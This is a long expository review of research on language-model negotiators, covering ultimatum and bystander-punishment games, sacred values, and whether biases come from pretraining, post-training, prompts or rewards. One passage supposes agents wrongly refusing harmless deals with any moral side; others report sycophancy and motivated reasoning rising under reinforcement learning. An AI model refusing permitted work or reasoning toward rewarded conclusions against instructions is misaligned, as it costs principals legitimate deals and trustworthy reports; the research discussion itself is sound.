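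## Refusing a profitable deal on principle

A negotiator whose offers arouse distrust can usually still get a deal by paying more, but some refusals are harder to overcome. People knowingly give up a gain when they turn down money because they find the split unfair, and when they refuse to sell certain things at any price.

### Rejecting an unfair split

The ultimatum game reduces bargaining to a single offer. A proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) notes that a responder who cared only about money would never reject a positive offer, yet people often reject unfair ones. They also often reject extremely generous offers, which can seem manipulative.

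In money terms every such rejection is an impasse, since even a $2 share of $10 leaves both players better off than nothing. How much people will give up depends on how strongly they dislike getting less than the other player. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt put this into a formula, which Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, applied to a language model. If the responder gets x out of a total of S, and x is the smaller share, the split is worth

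x − α[(S − x) − x]

to the responder. The square brackets contain the gap between the two shares, and α measures how much the responder minds it. A rejection is worth zero, so the responder should accept only if

x ≥ αS / (1 + 2α).

Corazzini and colleagues give 0.6 to 1.0 as the typical range of α in people. Someone in that range would reject $2 out of $10 and accept $4. The smallest offer they would accept is between $2.73 and $3.33, depending on their α.

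When an agent refuses an unfair split, its principal loses the money but may not object. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports an experiment in which people judged a rejection by a model acting for someone to be no less appropriate than one by a human. However, it is easier to approve of a rejection when someone else bears the loss, so a firm that loses a supplier this way might feel differently.

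### Punishing for others, accepting for oneself

Most of the evidence that language models will give up their own gains to enforce fairness comes from a different game. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,068 agents with 1,159 adults. Two players have earned 30 points together, and one of them divides the points, either equally or in his own favour (from 16:14 to 20:10). A bystander with 10 points then decides whether to punish the divider. Punishment wipes out the divider's points, but the bystander must give up between 0 and 9 points, and the other player gains nothing.

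The agents ran on GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, and each agent's prompt described the age, gender and psychological traits of one human participant. All four models punished more often than people did. The odds of punishing were about 12 times the human odds for o3-mini and about 45 times for DeepSeek-R1.

People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as punishment became more expensive. The models' response was close to all-or-none. They rarely punished an equal split, but punishment jumped at 16:14 and stayed about as high up to 20:10. Higher costs also reduced punishment less in the models than in people. The table comes from a statistical analysis of what predicted each decision. A positive number means that a factor made punishment more likely, and a negative number means less likely.

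| Bystander | Reported emotion | Cost of punishing |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.19 | −0.29 |
| o3-mini | 0.57 | −0.23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.56 | −0.18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.44 | −0.09 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.08 | +0.14 |

The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, came closest to people in their attention to cost, while GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing cost more. People took the cost into account even though 10 points were worth only 0.1 yuan, or between one and two US cents. The agents had nothing at stake, which may be why they gave cost less weight.

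The emotion scores need caution because asking for them caused some of the punishment. Each bystander rated how pleasant and how intense its feelings were before deciding, and when Liu, Dai and colleagues dropped these questions, both people and models punished less. A model that imitates human writing would also punish more after writing down a bad mood, since a character who has just declared that he is furious is likely to act on it. The drop in punishment is therefore not evidence, as Liu, Dai and colleagues claim, that the link between emotion and punishment is more than a pattern copied from training text.

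The ultimatum game gave nearly the opposite result. Corazzini and colleagues had Gemma-7B, a small open-weight model from Google, play it 100 times in each set-up, for totals of 2 to 10 points. Gemma accepted almost any positive offer when it was the responder. It also made generous offers as the proposer, averaging 46% to 48% of the total when the prompt gave the players genders.

Corazzini and colleagues still estimate Gemma's α at 0.454 and conclude that Gemma has a weaker form of the human concern for fairness. But a responder with that α would reject 1 or 2 points out of 10. The estimate may be too high because all offers were whole numbers. If a model accepts 1 point out of 4, the smallest positive offer possible, its α could be anywhere from zero to 0.5. In the 10-point game, accepting 1 point means α is no higher than 0.125.

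Gemma's results and those of the four bystander models seem contradictory because the models faced different decisions. A responder makes a decision about its own income, while a bystander judges how one stranger treated another, and "Should someone punish this?" has an obvious answer if the split is unfair. The unfairness was also milder in the bystander game, where the worst split left the victim a third of the points. Even a person with an α of 1 would barely accept that split as a responder, so most people would probably accept the splits that the bystander models punished.

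The models and prompts differed too, and Gemma did not have to report its feelings. A fair comparison would test the same model as both responder and bystander. With a 20:10 split, a responder gives up 10 points by refusing, and a bystander gives up 9 by punishing at the highest fee. If the model punished as a bystander but accepted as a responder, the difference would come from whether it was judging someone else's treatment or its own.

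An agent selling a car is in the responder's position, so Gemma's behaviour is the closer guide to bargaining. Another result suggests that models are accommodating when asked for their own price. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-4B for the lowest price at which it would sell small objects such as mugs and the highest price it would pay for them. People typically ask more for something they own than they would pay for it, which makes deals harder. Qwen3-4B did the opposite: on average, it would sell for $5.17 and buy for $7.89. Tak and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness may lead models to name a fair price when they should name their own.

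This willingness to accept can change with the agent's mood, or with how the prompt describes that mood. Sadness and disgust make people more likely to reject unfair offers. Tak and colleagues induced these emotions in Qwen3-4B, either by describing them in the prompt or by altering the network's internal activity, and reported that the model also rejected more unfair offers. In their other tasks, descriptions in the prompt often had exaggerated effects. For example, a model told that it was mildly afraid never gambled. The written reasoning in these cases stayed calm and used the emotion as a premise, roughly "the user wants me to show fear, so I will avoid the gamble".

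A model can refuse a profitable deal as a person would when its prompt includes a reason to feel bad. A firm that gives its agent a proud or bitter personality may therefore find that the agent turns down such deals.

### Values that have no price

A responder who rejects $2 would probably accept $4, but some people reject any sum. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) define a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely important, so its members refuse to compare it with ordinary goods. They call exchanging such a value for money a taboo trade-off. Examples include selling votes or the right to adopt an orphan.

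In one experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital director who must decide whether to spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for a five-year-old or on the hospital's other needs. Some read that Robert decided quickly, and others that he thought long and hard. Participants then rated the decision on scales that the researchers combined into a measure of outrage from 1 to 7.

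People resent anyone who needs time to weigh a life against money, but they want a decision-maker to agonise over a choice between two lives. In one story, Robert had to choose between money and the life of a boy named Johnny. Readers' outrage averaged 1.51 when he saved Johnny at once and 3.43 when he saved him after long thought. In another version, Robert had one liver and two dying boys, and readers were more critical of a quick decision (4.37) than of a slow one (3.18).

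Just making or considering an offer can do damage in a negotiation. An agent that gave a grieving family a careful list of the advantages of selling the family grave might offend them, even if it ended by advising against the sale.

In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007), Ginges, Atran and colleagues tested whether money makes such refusals firmer. They surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students about hypothetical peace deals. All the participants opposed the compromises in these deals, and some, whom the study calls moral absolutists, ruled them out however much their people would benefit. Among the settlers, 46% were absolutists about giving up land.

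Each participant saw one of three versions of a deal, chosen at random. In the first version shown to settlers, Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank, absorb no Palestinian refugees, and live beside a Palestinian state. The second added $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years. In the third, instead of the money, Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them.

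Money made non-absolutists less hostile to the deal, but it made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. The symbolic concession had the opposite effect on absolutists. Among absolutist settlers, it cut the odds of intense support for violence to a quarter of their level under the plain deal. Among absolutist students, who considered different deals, it cut the odds of intense anger and disgust by about half.

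The concession to settlers added nothing practical, since Israel would not have absorbed refugees under any version of the deal. Symbolic concessions also didn't make people more confident that the peace would hold. They seem to have mattered because of what the other side gave up. Ginges and colleagues also quote leaders who asked for symbolic concessions. A Hamas spokesman said in 2006 that an Israeli apology for 1948 would open the way to talks about the refugees' return, and a former Israeli general said that Israel could deal with Hamas once Hamas recognised Israel's right to exist.

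These survey responses show when a sacred value can cause an impasse, though they don't show that anyone would have signed a deal. If a value is beyond price, no sum of money leaves its holder better off, so talks that offer only money have no bargaining zone and no deal is missed. But if the holder would accept an apology or a matching sacrifice, a deal is possible, and negotiators who keep raising the price will make it harder to reach.

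Sacred values also tend to be less absolute than their holders claim. In *Thinking the unthinkable*, Tetlock (2003) reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone redescribes it as a routine decision or as a tragic choice between two sacred values. Baron and Leshner leave open how absolute such values are, and note that negotiators sometimes declare them as a ploy. For example, a seller who says the family home is not for sale at any price may only be trying to get a higher offer.

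### Refusals that post-training may instil

Developers use post-training to make language models less likely to give harmful replies, and a user who offers to pay for a forbidden answer isn't supposed to get it. On the surface, this refusal resembles a sacred value. *Protected Values*, Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca's 1997 paper, suggests a reason to take the resemblance seriously, which is that such values express absolute rules about actions, not about their consequences. A model could follow a rule of this kind, such as "Never help to forge a document", without any feeling of outrage.

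*From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgenticPay, a set of simulated markets in which agents negotiate a price and terms such as delivery time or lease length. In a small additional test, a scripted buyer offered the full asking price but slipped an extreme clause into the text of its message, such as a right to refunds for a century or to renew a lease for life at a frozen rent. Sellers running on GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL-32B consistently spotted and refused these clauses. The study does not report how often they did so, and it did not vary how extreme the clauses were.

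These refusals protected the seller. The full asking price is worth very little if the buyer can demand its money back at any time in the next hundred years, so even a purely selfish seller would refuse. Such a refusal is not an impasse, because the deal would have left the seller worse off. It would be an impasse only if the talks collapsed over the clause even though the buyer would have bought without it.

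Models that refuse an outrageous clause may still accept more ordinary bad terms. In the main AgenticPay experiments, each model's agreed contracts captured at least 57% of the possible joint gain on average. When Liu, Gu and colleagues counted failed talks and losing deals as zero, the average for Qwen3-VL-32B was 35%. This implies that roughly 40% of its negotiations failed or left someone worse off, although only 5.7% ran out of time.

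A test of whether an agent refuses deals on principle would need a term that benefits the seller and harms someone else. Suppose a buyer offers $1,000 above the asking price for a used car if the seller's agent backdates the safety inspection. An agent that refuses forgoes the seller's extra $1,000 to protect other people on the road. It would be odd to call this refusal an impasse, because its purpose is to stop the buyer and seller from gaining by endangering others.

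The refusals that could cause real impasses are the mistaken ones, in which an agent turns down a harmless deal because it resembles a harmful one. A seller of laboratory glassware might lose customers this way. *Protected values and omission bias* found in experiments on people that those with protected values were especially inclined to judge harmful acts more severely than harmful failures to act. Signing a contract is an act and letting talks lapse is an omission, so a model that had learned the same bias might prefer to walk away from any deal with a moral side to it, however much it lost by doing so. None of the experiments described here tested models for this. Limits that a principal writes into the prompt are a separate matter, since an agent that obeys them is following instructions.

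### When moral judgment leaks into prices

A model's moral training might also affect its bargaining even when it doesn't refuse a deal, by changing its estimates of what things are worth. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) wrote 68 sentences in which someone does something good, neutral or bad while an unrelated object is in the background. In one, the narrator donates a kidney in the presence of a nurse with a $7,500 Omega watch. In another, the narrator sells fake cancer medicine where a $1,599 clock is on display. Models rated the economic value involved from −10 to +10. The table shows how closely these ratings followed the morality of the scene and the object's retail price, with 0 meaning no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

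| Model | Correlation with morality | Correlation with price |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.00 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.0 | −0.04 | 0.41 |

When Qwen2.5 7B rated the objects without the stories, its ratings roughly tracked their prices, with a correlation of 0.78. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya suspect that models confuse different kinds of good because one word covers them all and post-training doesn't necessarily separate them. Removing the part of the internal activity that represents morality reduced the confusion.

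People in the study rated the morality and grammar of similar sentences, and morality did not affect their grammar ratings. They did not rate economic value; the study used retail prices as the standard instead. Perhaps people would also undervalue a clock in a criminal's shop. A model may also have rated the worth of the whole scene, in which a donated kidney is worth more than a watch.

If the effect carries over to bargaining, a buyer's agent might offer too little for a good clock because it disapproved of the seller. This would narrow the bargaining zone much as a discount for distrust does, while bidding more for a virtuous seller's clock would widen it. The effect is almost the reverse of a sacred value, because a person with a sacred value refuses to weigh morality against money, while these models let moral judgments affect prices when they should not. Neither GPT-4o mini nor Gemini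 2.0 showed the effect, so it may be fading as models improve.

### Looking for sacred values in models

Research on people suggests three signs that a model holds a sacred value: its resistance to a deal does not depend on the quantity at stake, increases when someone offers money, and decreases after a symbolic concession.

Ignoring quantity is the only sign of a principled refusal that has been even loosely tested in language models. *What's bad is easy* gives the example of a person who won't eat genetically modified food, whatever the food, its cost or the genes involved. The bystander models behaved a little like this when they punished a 16:14 split about as readily as a 20:10 one. But three of the four punished less as the price of punishing rose, so they weighed fairness against cost. Ignoring quantity is also a weak sign of protected values in people. In two experiments in *Protected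 values and omission bias*, people with such values showed only a slight tendency to disregard the number of harmful acts.

No experiment described here offered a model money to give up a value and checked whether the offer made it more stubborn. In AgenticPay the scripted buyer always offered the full asking price, so the results can't show the effect of a higher price. GPT-3.5 punished more as the fee for punishing rose, but that doesn't test the effect of paying a model to abandon a principle, because the fee was for acting on one.

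The effect of symbolic concessions to a model's values is also untested. In Chen's experiments on group favouritism, victims gave almost nothing to members who had cheated them, even after an apology. This suggests apologies don't automatically soften models, although the victims were protecting their points rather than a sacred value.

A single experiment could look for all three signs. An agent would negotiate for a town whose old cemetery a developer wants to buy. The law would allow the town to move the graves, the prompt would leave the decision to the agent, and the town would profit from selling at $1 million. Different copies of the agent would receive offers of $1 million, $5 million or $25 million, for a cemetery with ten graves or a thousand. Other copies would be offered $1 million plus the developer's promise to give up a memorial to its own founder on the same site.

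An agent that weighed costs and benefits would accept more often as the price rose and the number of graves fell, whereas one with something like a sacred value would refuse however few graves there were, refuse more firmly at $25 million, and soften when the developer made a sacrifice. An agent might also refuse a very high offer because it looks like a bribe, so a control group should sell a car park of the same size, for which $25 million would be equally suspicious. Another control group should receive an equally warm message without the sacrifice, because a model trained to be agreeable might soften in response to the tone alone.

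## Which biases text training can pass on

An agent that refused $25 million for a cemetery would look like a person with a sacred value, but the refusal wouldn't show how the agent acquired the habit. It could plausibly have done so in at least four ways. The example of a seller's agent that breaks off talks after an insulting first offer shows how they differ.

A language-model negotiator may have learned a bias from people's behaviour in its training text. If so, the bias should already exist at the end of pretraining, persist when post-training changes, and appear in situations that look nothing like a psychology experiment.

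The agent may instead have learned from published accounts of such behaviour. Psychology papers and popular books describe the ultimatum game and its usual result, so a model trained on them can learn what participants typically do. If so, it should show the effect mostly in tasks that resemble a known experiment, and at roughly the published strength.

Post-training on human preferences is another possible source. Developers often ask people which of two answers is better and train the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. If people prefer answers in which an agent stands up to a rude buyer, the model will learn to do the same. If the habit comes from this training, it should be weak before post-training and change with the preference data.

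Or the habit may come from a prompt that cast the agent as a proud homeowner, in which case it should appear and disappear with the role. *Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) gives an early example. When asked directly, GPT-3.5 answered that physical disability has no link to mathematical ability. But when it was told to answer as a physically disabled person, its scores on 24 sets of reasoning questions were on average 33% lower than when it was told to answer as an able-bodied person. The stereotype still had to come from training, but the role triggered it.

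The cleanest test would be to pretrain the same model on two different bodies of text, post-train both versions identically and compare them. This is very expensive, so most researchers change the later stages of training instead, or only the prompt.

### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Earlier studies found that post-training can reduce some biases and introduce others. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) summarises one study in which intuitive errors made by earlier GPT models weakened or vanished in ChatGPT, and another in which instruction tuning, the part of post-training that uses examples of requests and good responses, introduced biases that the pretrained model lacked.

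A bias that appears after instruction tuning may come from the instruction data, or it may already have been in the pretrained model, which followed instructions too poorly to show it. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated these possibilities in experiments on 32 cognitive biases in two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B.

They measured each bias by comparing the model's answers to two versions of a question. For anchoring, one version asked what percentage of a budget the model would allocate to some purpose. The other version asked the same thing, but first asked whether the model intended to allocate more than 74%. They converted the difference between the answers into a score from −1 to 1, where a positive score indicates the bias found in people and a negative score indicates its reverse.

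The researchers first checked how much of a model's bias was due to chance. They tuned each model three times on its usual instruction data, changing only the random seed, which affects, for example, the order of the examples. Some scores changed considerably between seeds. The averages were steadier, and they correlated with the scores of the developers' own tuned versions at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

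Itzhak and colleagues then tuned both models on both instruction datasets, again with three seeds per combination, which produced 12 models. OLMo's usual data, Tulu-2, consists of conversations between users and assistants, while T5's, Flan, covers more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format. If biases come from the instruction data, all the models tuned on Flan should have similar biases, whereas if they come from pretraining, all the OLMo models should.

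The results fit the second prediction better. The researchers treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space. On average, models with different pretraining were 12% farther apart than models with the same pretraining, while models tuned on different instruction data were only 4% farther apart than models tuned on the same data. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned on two common datasets also grouped mainly by pretrained model.

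A 12% difference is modest, so two models with the same pretraining could still differ a lot. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the training text, because OLMo and T5 differ in other ways, including architecture. It did not include training on preferences or rewards.

The original models' scores are a further problem for the idea that models inherit human biases. The certainty effect is the tendency to overvalue sure outcomes, and belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable.

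| Bias | OLMo, pretrained | OLMo, tuned | T5, pretrained | T5, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

Both models learned from human writing, but on the first two measures only T5 showed the human bias, while OLMo showed the reverse. Most of the OLMo models still showed the reverse bias after Itzhak and colleagues tuned them on T5's data. Pretraining therefore seems to influence which biases a model shows, but these need not be the biases of the people who wrote the text.

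### What later training adds

A bias that survives changes of wording is more likely to come from pretraining. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-3 to make 4,442 kinds of arbitrary choice, each 30 times directly and once in each of 30 everyday scenes. When asked directly for a random popular butterfly, the instruction-tuned model always named the monarch. It also named the monarch in 93% of the scenes, such as choosing a picture for a birthday invitation. When asked for a random number, it gave 42 in 73% of direct answers but in only 13% of the scenes.

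Vo and colleagues call a strong preference deep if it persists when the scene changes and shallow if it doesn't. The table shows how common each kind was as training went on.

| Stage of training | Questions with a deep preference | Questions with a shallow preference |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| Instruction tuning | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| All post-training, including rewards | 12.6% | 38.9% |

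Most deep preferences were present before post-training, which mainly added shallow ones. The method would also suit bargaining, although a taste for monarch butterflies is not a cognitive bias and would not cause an impasse. Researchers could make the same insulting offer in a house sale, a supply contract and a flea market, and see whether the agent walks out each time.

The usual explanation for sycophancy, which could make an agent overrate its principal's case, is training on people's preferences. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested this explanation in *Many Biases, One Circuit* by adding hints at a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably B. They then looked inside the models for the attention heads responsible. Attention heads are small components that carry information from one part of the text to another.

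Gupta, Zhang and Jin reset eight attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B to the state they would have had without the hint. This restored 69% to 92% of the correct answers that the hint had changed, while resetting eight random heads restored at most 8%. When they copied these heads' settings from a pretrained model into its post-trained version, that version followed hints about as often as before, which suggests that post-training had not built the habit into these heads.

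Most pretrained models also followed hints when given the questions as plain text. They rarely did in chat format, mainly because they could hardly answer questions in that format and so had few correct answers to change. This may be why *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that pretrained models almost never follow such hints.

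After training on only about 200 ordinary examples of an assistant's replies, none of which contained a hint, a pretrained Llama gave in to hints in chat at least as often as a version tuned on 939,000 examples. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts, then made hints more effective in 12 of 13 comparisons. So the mechanism came from pretraining, and post-training changed when and how strongly the models used it. The same heads contributed only modestly to sycophancy when models wrote free-form answers, as negotiating agents do.

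Some biases seem to begin in post-training. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) traces models' geopolitical biases to this stage, and the models that marked down statements by Chinese or American authors may have acquired that bias at the same stage.

Even then, pretraining can still influence an agent through the reward model used in much preference training. This is a separate model that learns from people's choices and then grades answers in their place, and it starts out as a pretrained model itself. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama favoured words about agency, such as achievement, while those built on Gemma favoured words about communion, such as friendship. More preference data reduced the difference, but in one set of reward models a marked difference remained after more than 630,000 human preferences. If such a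 model graded negotiations, its biases could affect how readily an agent learned to compromise.

### Copying people, and copying papers about people

Language models copy human choices even when those choices reveal nothing worth copying. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two imaginary currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. They added that people preferred 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas. Since 28 coins are worth more than 26, this choice doesn't show that people prefer Tenits as a currency.

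The models then chose between a sure payment in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability. They took the sure payment more often when it was in the currency people had chosen. GPT-4o concluded in every response that people preferred that currency. The models copied these uninformative choices about as much as choices that revealed a preference, such as taking 26 Tenits over 28 Tanas. They copied less when copying cost them more, but they did not stop.

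Another experiment tested loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Yechiam and Tarabeih told models about a group of people who had accepted or rejected a series of coin-toss bets, then offered the models the same bets. Models that read about loss-averse people became more loss-averse than models that read about people who sought gains. The size of the group, 43 or 10,583 people, made no significant difference.

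Finally, the researchers gave the models abstracts of real papers on loss aversion. A loss-aversion value of 2 means that losing $1 hurts as much as winning $2 pleases, and 1 means no loss aversion. GPT-4o's choices implied a value of 1.09 with no abstract, 1.04 after an abstract that put the human figure at 1.07, and 1.79 after one that put it at 1.96, even though that paper described loss aversion as a bias. Qwen's value moved in the same direction but much less, from 1.05 to 1.17.

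This last result is weaker evidence of unprompted copying than the currency and coin-toss experiments, because the prompt told the models to answer using "only" the information provided. A model given the information that people are loss-averse, and told to use nothing else, has little basis for behaving differently from them.

All these experiments change only the prompt, not the training. A model may treat a paper in its prompt as a guide to the task, whereas in pretraining the same paper is mixed with a vast amount of other text, including papers that dispute its findings. A description of a bias in a prompt can make a model show that bias, but this doesn't establish that such descriptions in the training data had the same effect.

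Training a model on descriptions of behaviour can change how it behaves, at least when the descriptions are of AI systems. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Adding accounts of well-behaved AI cut the models' rate of misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%, and adding accounts of badly behaved AI raised it. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them. A similar experiment could test whether adding or removing papers about anchoring and reactive devaluation changes how the finished models bargain.

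### When the model knows the experiment

A model may reproduce a famous result because it recognises the experiment and plays the participant. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested this by running classic experiments with two prompts, one that named the experiment and one that presented the same task as routine work. Bose also replaced the textbook material with invented equivalents, such as unfamiliar symbols instead of lines of different lengths.

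The table shows results for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, with no assigned personality. Conformity is the share of answers that followed a group's obvious mistake. Framing is the change in preference for a safe option when the prompt describes the same outcomes as gains rather than losses. Sunk cost is the extra willingness to continue a failing project after spending money on it. Anchoring is 0 if the suggested number had no effect on the answer and 1 if the model gave that number as its answer.

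| Effect | People | Model, experiment not named | Model, experiment named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.83 |
| Framing | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| Sunk cost | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Anchoring, known facts | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Anchoring, invented quantities | 0.49 | 0.95 | 1.01 |

In the conformity experiment, the model sometimes wrote down the right answer and then overrode it to follow the group. It may have recognised the experiment or taken the experiment's name as an instruction to conform. Two Llama models hardly conformed under either prompt. But when Bose named the experiment and gave Llama 3.3 70B an agreeable personality, it conformed in 46% of trials with the textbook lines and 4% with the invented symbols. This difference would be expected if the model was recalling a particular experiment.

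Anchoring did not depend on the name. The suggested number had no effect when the model could already give the answer, but the model repeated the number when the quantity was invented. Bose points out that this may be perfectly sensible, since the number was then the only information available. Unlike the model, people are partly swayed by an anchor even when they know something about the subject.

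The opening offers that moved prices in simulated sales may have worked in a similar way. A buyer's agent that doesn't know what an old camera is worth can reasonably learn something from the asking price. To find out how much of the effect is bias, researchers could give some agents accurate market prices and measure how much the opening offer still influences them.

Many bargaining experiments are well known too, including the ultimatum game and the motorcyclist's lawsuit. Each test should therefore run with the experiment's name, without it, and in a disguised version. A bias that appears only when the prompt includes the experiment's name would matter little to a firm, because its negotiations with suppliers don't include that name.

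### Motivated reasoning without a side

Causes of impasse that depend on motives should be the hardest to pass on through text. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) looked for one such motive by repeating four studies of American political opinion with ten models, from GPT-4o mini to Claude 4.5 Haiku.

In one of the original studies, people read about an energy law and learned which party supported it. Some expected to justify their party affiliation later. This gave them a reason to side with their party, and their opinions moved towards its position. Others expected to justify their opinion of the law, which gave them a reason to be accurate.

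Pate and colleagues gave the models the same texts and compared the average answers across conditions. The models often declined to answer, so only 22 of the 40 combinations of model and study produced enough data. In three of these, the models' answers had a statistically significant positive correlation with people's, and the highest correlation was 0.53. Asking the models to explain their reasoning did not produce a closer match. In one study, the researchers also gave the models demographic profiles like the human participants', but this did not reproduce the human pattern either.

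This is evidence against training on text about partisans making a model reason like one whenever politics comes up. It is weaker evidence about negotiators. The models in the main experiment belonged to no party, so they had no party loyalty for a cue to trigger, whereas a negotiating agent always has a side. A role alone can also give people a self-serving bias, and models did favour the user in personal disputes. The replications make it less likely that models have a general tendency to reach convenient conclusions, but leave open whether they lean towards a side they are told to represent.

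### What could carry each cause

The five causes of impasse differ in how much they depend on the negotiator having a motive. For each cause, the table lists this dependence and the evidence that language models show the cause at all.

| Cause | What drives it in people | Could text alone carry it? | Evidence in language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-serving bias | Selective use of evidence, prompted by a wish or just by a role | Yes, if a role is enough | Strong for siding with a user in disputes; mixed for dividing goods; no test in bargaining |
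| Anchoring | Too little adjustment, or attention to reasons that fit the number | Yes | Strong for prices in simulated sales, though some of the effect may be reasonable |
| Overconfidence | Optimism and neglect of the other side's case | Yes, as a habit of predicting success | Strong in debates and software tasks; no test with settlement offers |
| Reactive devaluation | Reasonable suspicion, plus a motive to resist an opponent | The suspicion, yes; the excess perhaps by imitation | Weak, from ratings of political statements and games with group labels |
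| Sacred values | Moral commitment, and anger at offers of money | A rule against certain acts, yes; the anger perhaps by imitation | Very weak; no test of whether money hardens a refusal |

The evidence is strongest for causes of impasse that don't require a motive. This may be because training on text passes them on more easily, but researchers have also tested them more, and prices are easier to measure than resentment.

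No one has shown that human text is the source of any of the five biases. Itzhak and colleagues came closest with anchoring, one of the 32 biases they studied, but their conclusion was about the overall pattern of scores. A model could also develop anchoring without copying people, because predicting text requires letting earlier numbers influence later ones. Overconfidence could instead come from post-training, which may reward answers that sound confident.

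### Rewards that work like motives

Training on the results of negotiations could give a model a substitute for a human motive, although the argument so far has assumed that a model can get a motive only by imitating people who have one. A model whose training rewarded winning may turn down the same offer as a person who wants to win, whatever either of them feels.

In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a buyer's agent built on the 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. When the bargaining zone ran from the seller's cost C to the buyer's budget B, a deal at price P earned the buyer

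R = (B − P) / (B − C).

This is the buyer's share of the total gain. A failed negotiation earned 0, and an offer above the budget earned −1.

Under this rule, any deal inside the bargaining zone is at least as good as none, so an agent never benefits from an impasse itself. But risking one may raise its average score. A buyer that always settles in the middle averages 0.5. A tougher buyer that gets 80% of the gain but loses 30% of its deals averages 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Training will favour the tougher buyer, even though more of its negotiations fail.

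Early in training, the agent opened close to its budget. It soon learned to open very low, but got stuck between the 12th and 20th rounds of training because sellers kept walking away. It then moderated its opening offers and learned to persuade, and about 90% of its negotiations ended in deals. With a $56 budget for a beauty product, the untrained model had opened at $50 and ended up offering all $56, while the trained model opened at $10 and paid $30.

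The trained buyer reached a deal in 75.0% of negotiations with GPT-5.4, a stronger seller that was not used in its training, compared with 91.4% for an untrained GPT-5.4 buyer. But the trained buyer's average reward was 0.41, more than twice the untrained buyer's 0.18, so its principal did better on average despite the extra failures.

Other projects have produced similarly tough negotiators. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on several kinds of negotiation. As a buyer, it opened below its target price 78% of the time, up from 3% before training. It learned to set anchors because they worked, and did not need to imitate human hagglers to do so.

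Rewards can also make an agent a softer bargainer. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) first tuned two Qwen3 models on examples of bargaining, which roughly doubled the models' share of the gains but led to fewer deals. Reinforcement learning then restored the deals but eroded the increase in their share. The researchers attribute this to the reward, which did not distinguish sensibly walking away from foolishly accepting.

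Reinforcement learning can affect a model's reasoning as well as its tactics. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) reports that models' motivated reasoning increased during this training when the rewarded behaviour conflicted with their instructions. Pate and colleagues' mostly negative results may therefore not hold for an agent trained for months by reinforcement learning to win negotiations.

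None of this yet amounts to spite. A buyer that walks out in anger earns nothing under Liu, Chen and colleagues' rule, so their training should discourage anger. A different reward could encourage something very like it. Suppose a developer wants an agent that beats its opponents, and rewards it for its own share of the gain minus the other side's. With a share of x, the reward is

x − (1 − x) = 2x − 1,

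which is negative whenever x is below one half. The agent would then learn to reject every deal that gave it the smaller share, just as some people do in the ultimatum game. Two such agents could agree only on an exactly equal split, and even that would earn them no more than walking away.

Even without this kind of reward, an agent that meets the same opponents repeatedly might learn to refuse low offers, because a reputation for refusing them brings better offers later. These refusals would look like pride. Researchers could check whether the habit came from human text or from the rewards by testing the same model before and after training on negotiations, using low offers from strangers it would never meet again. If it refused only after that training, the rewards would be the more likely source.

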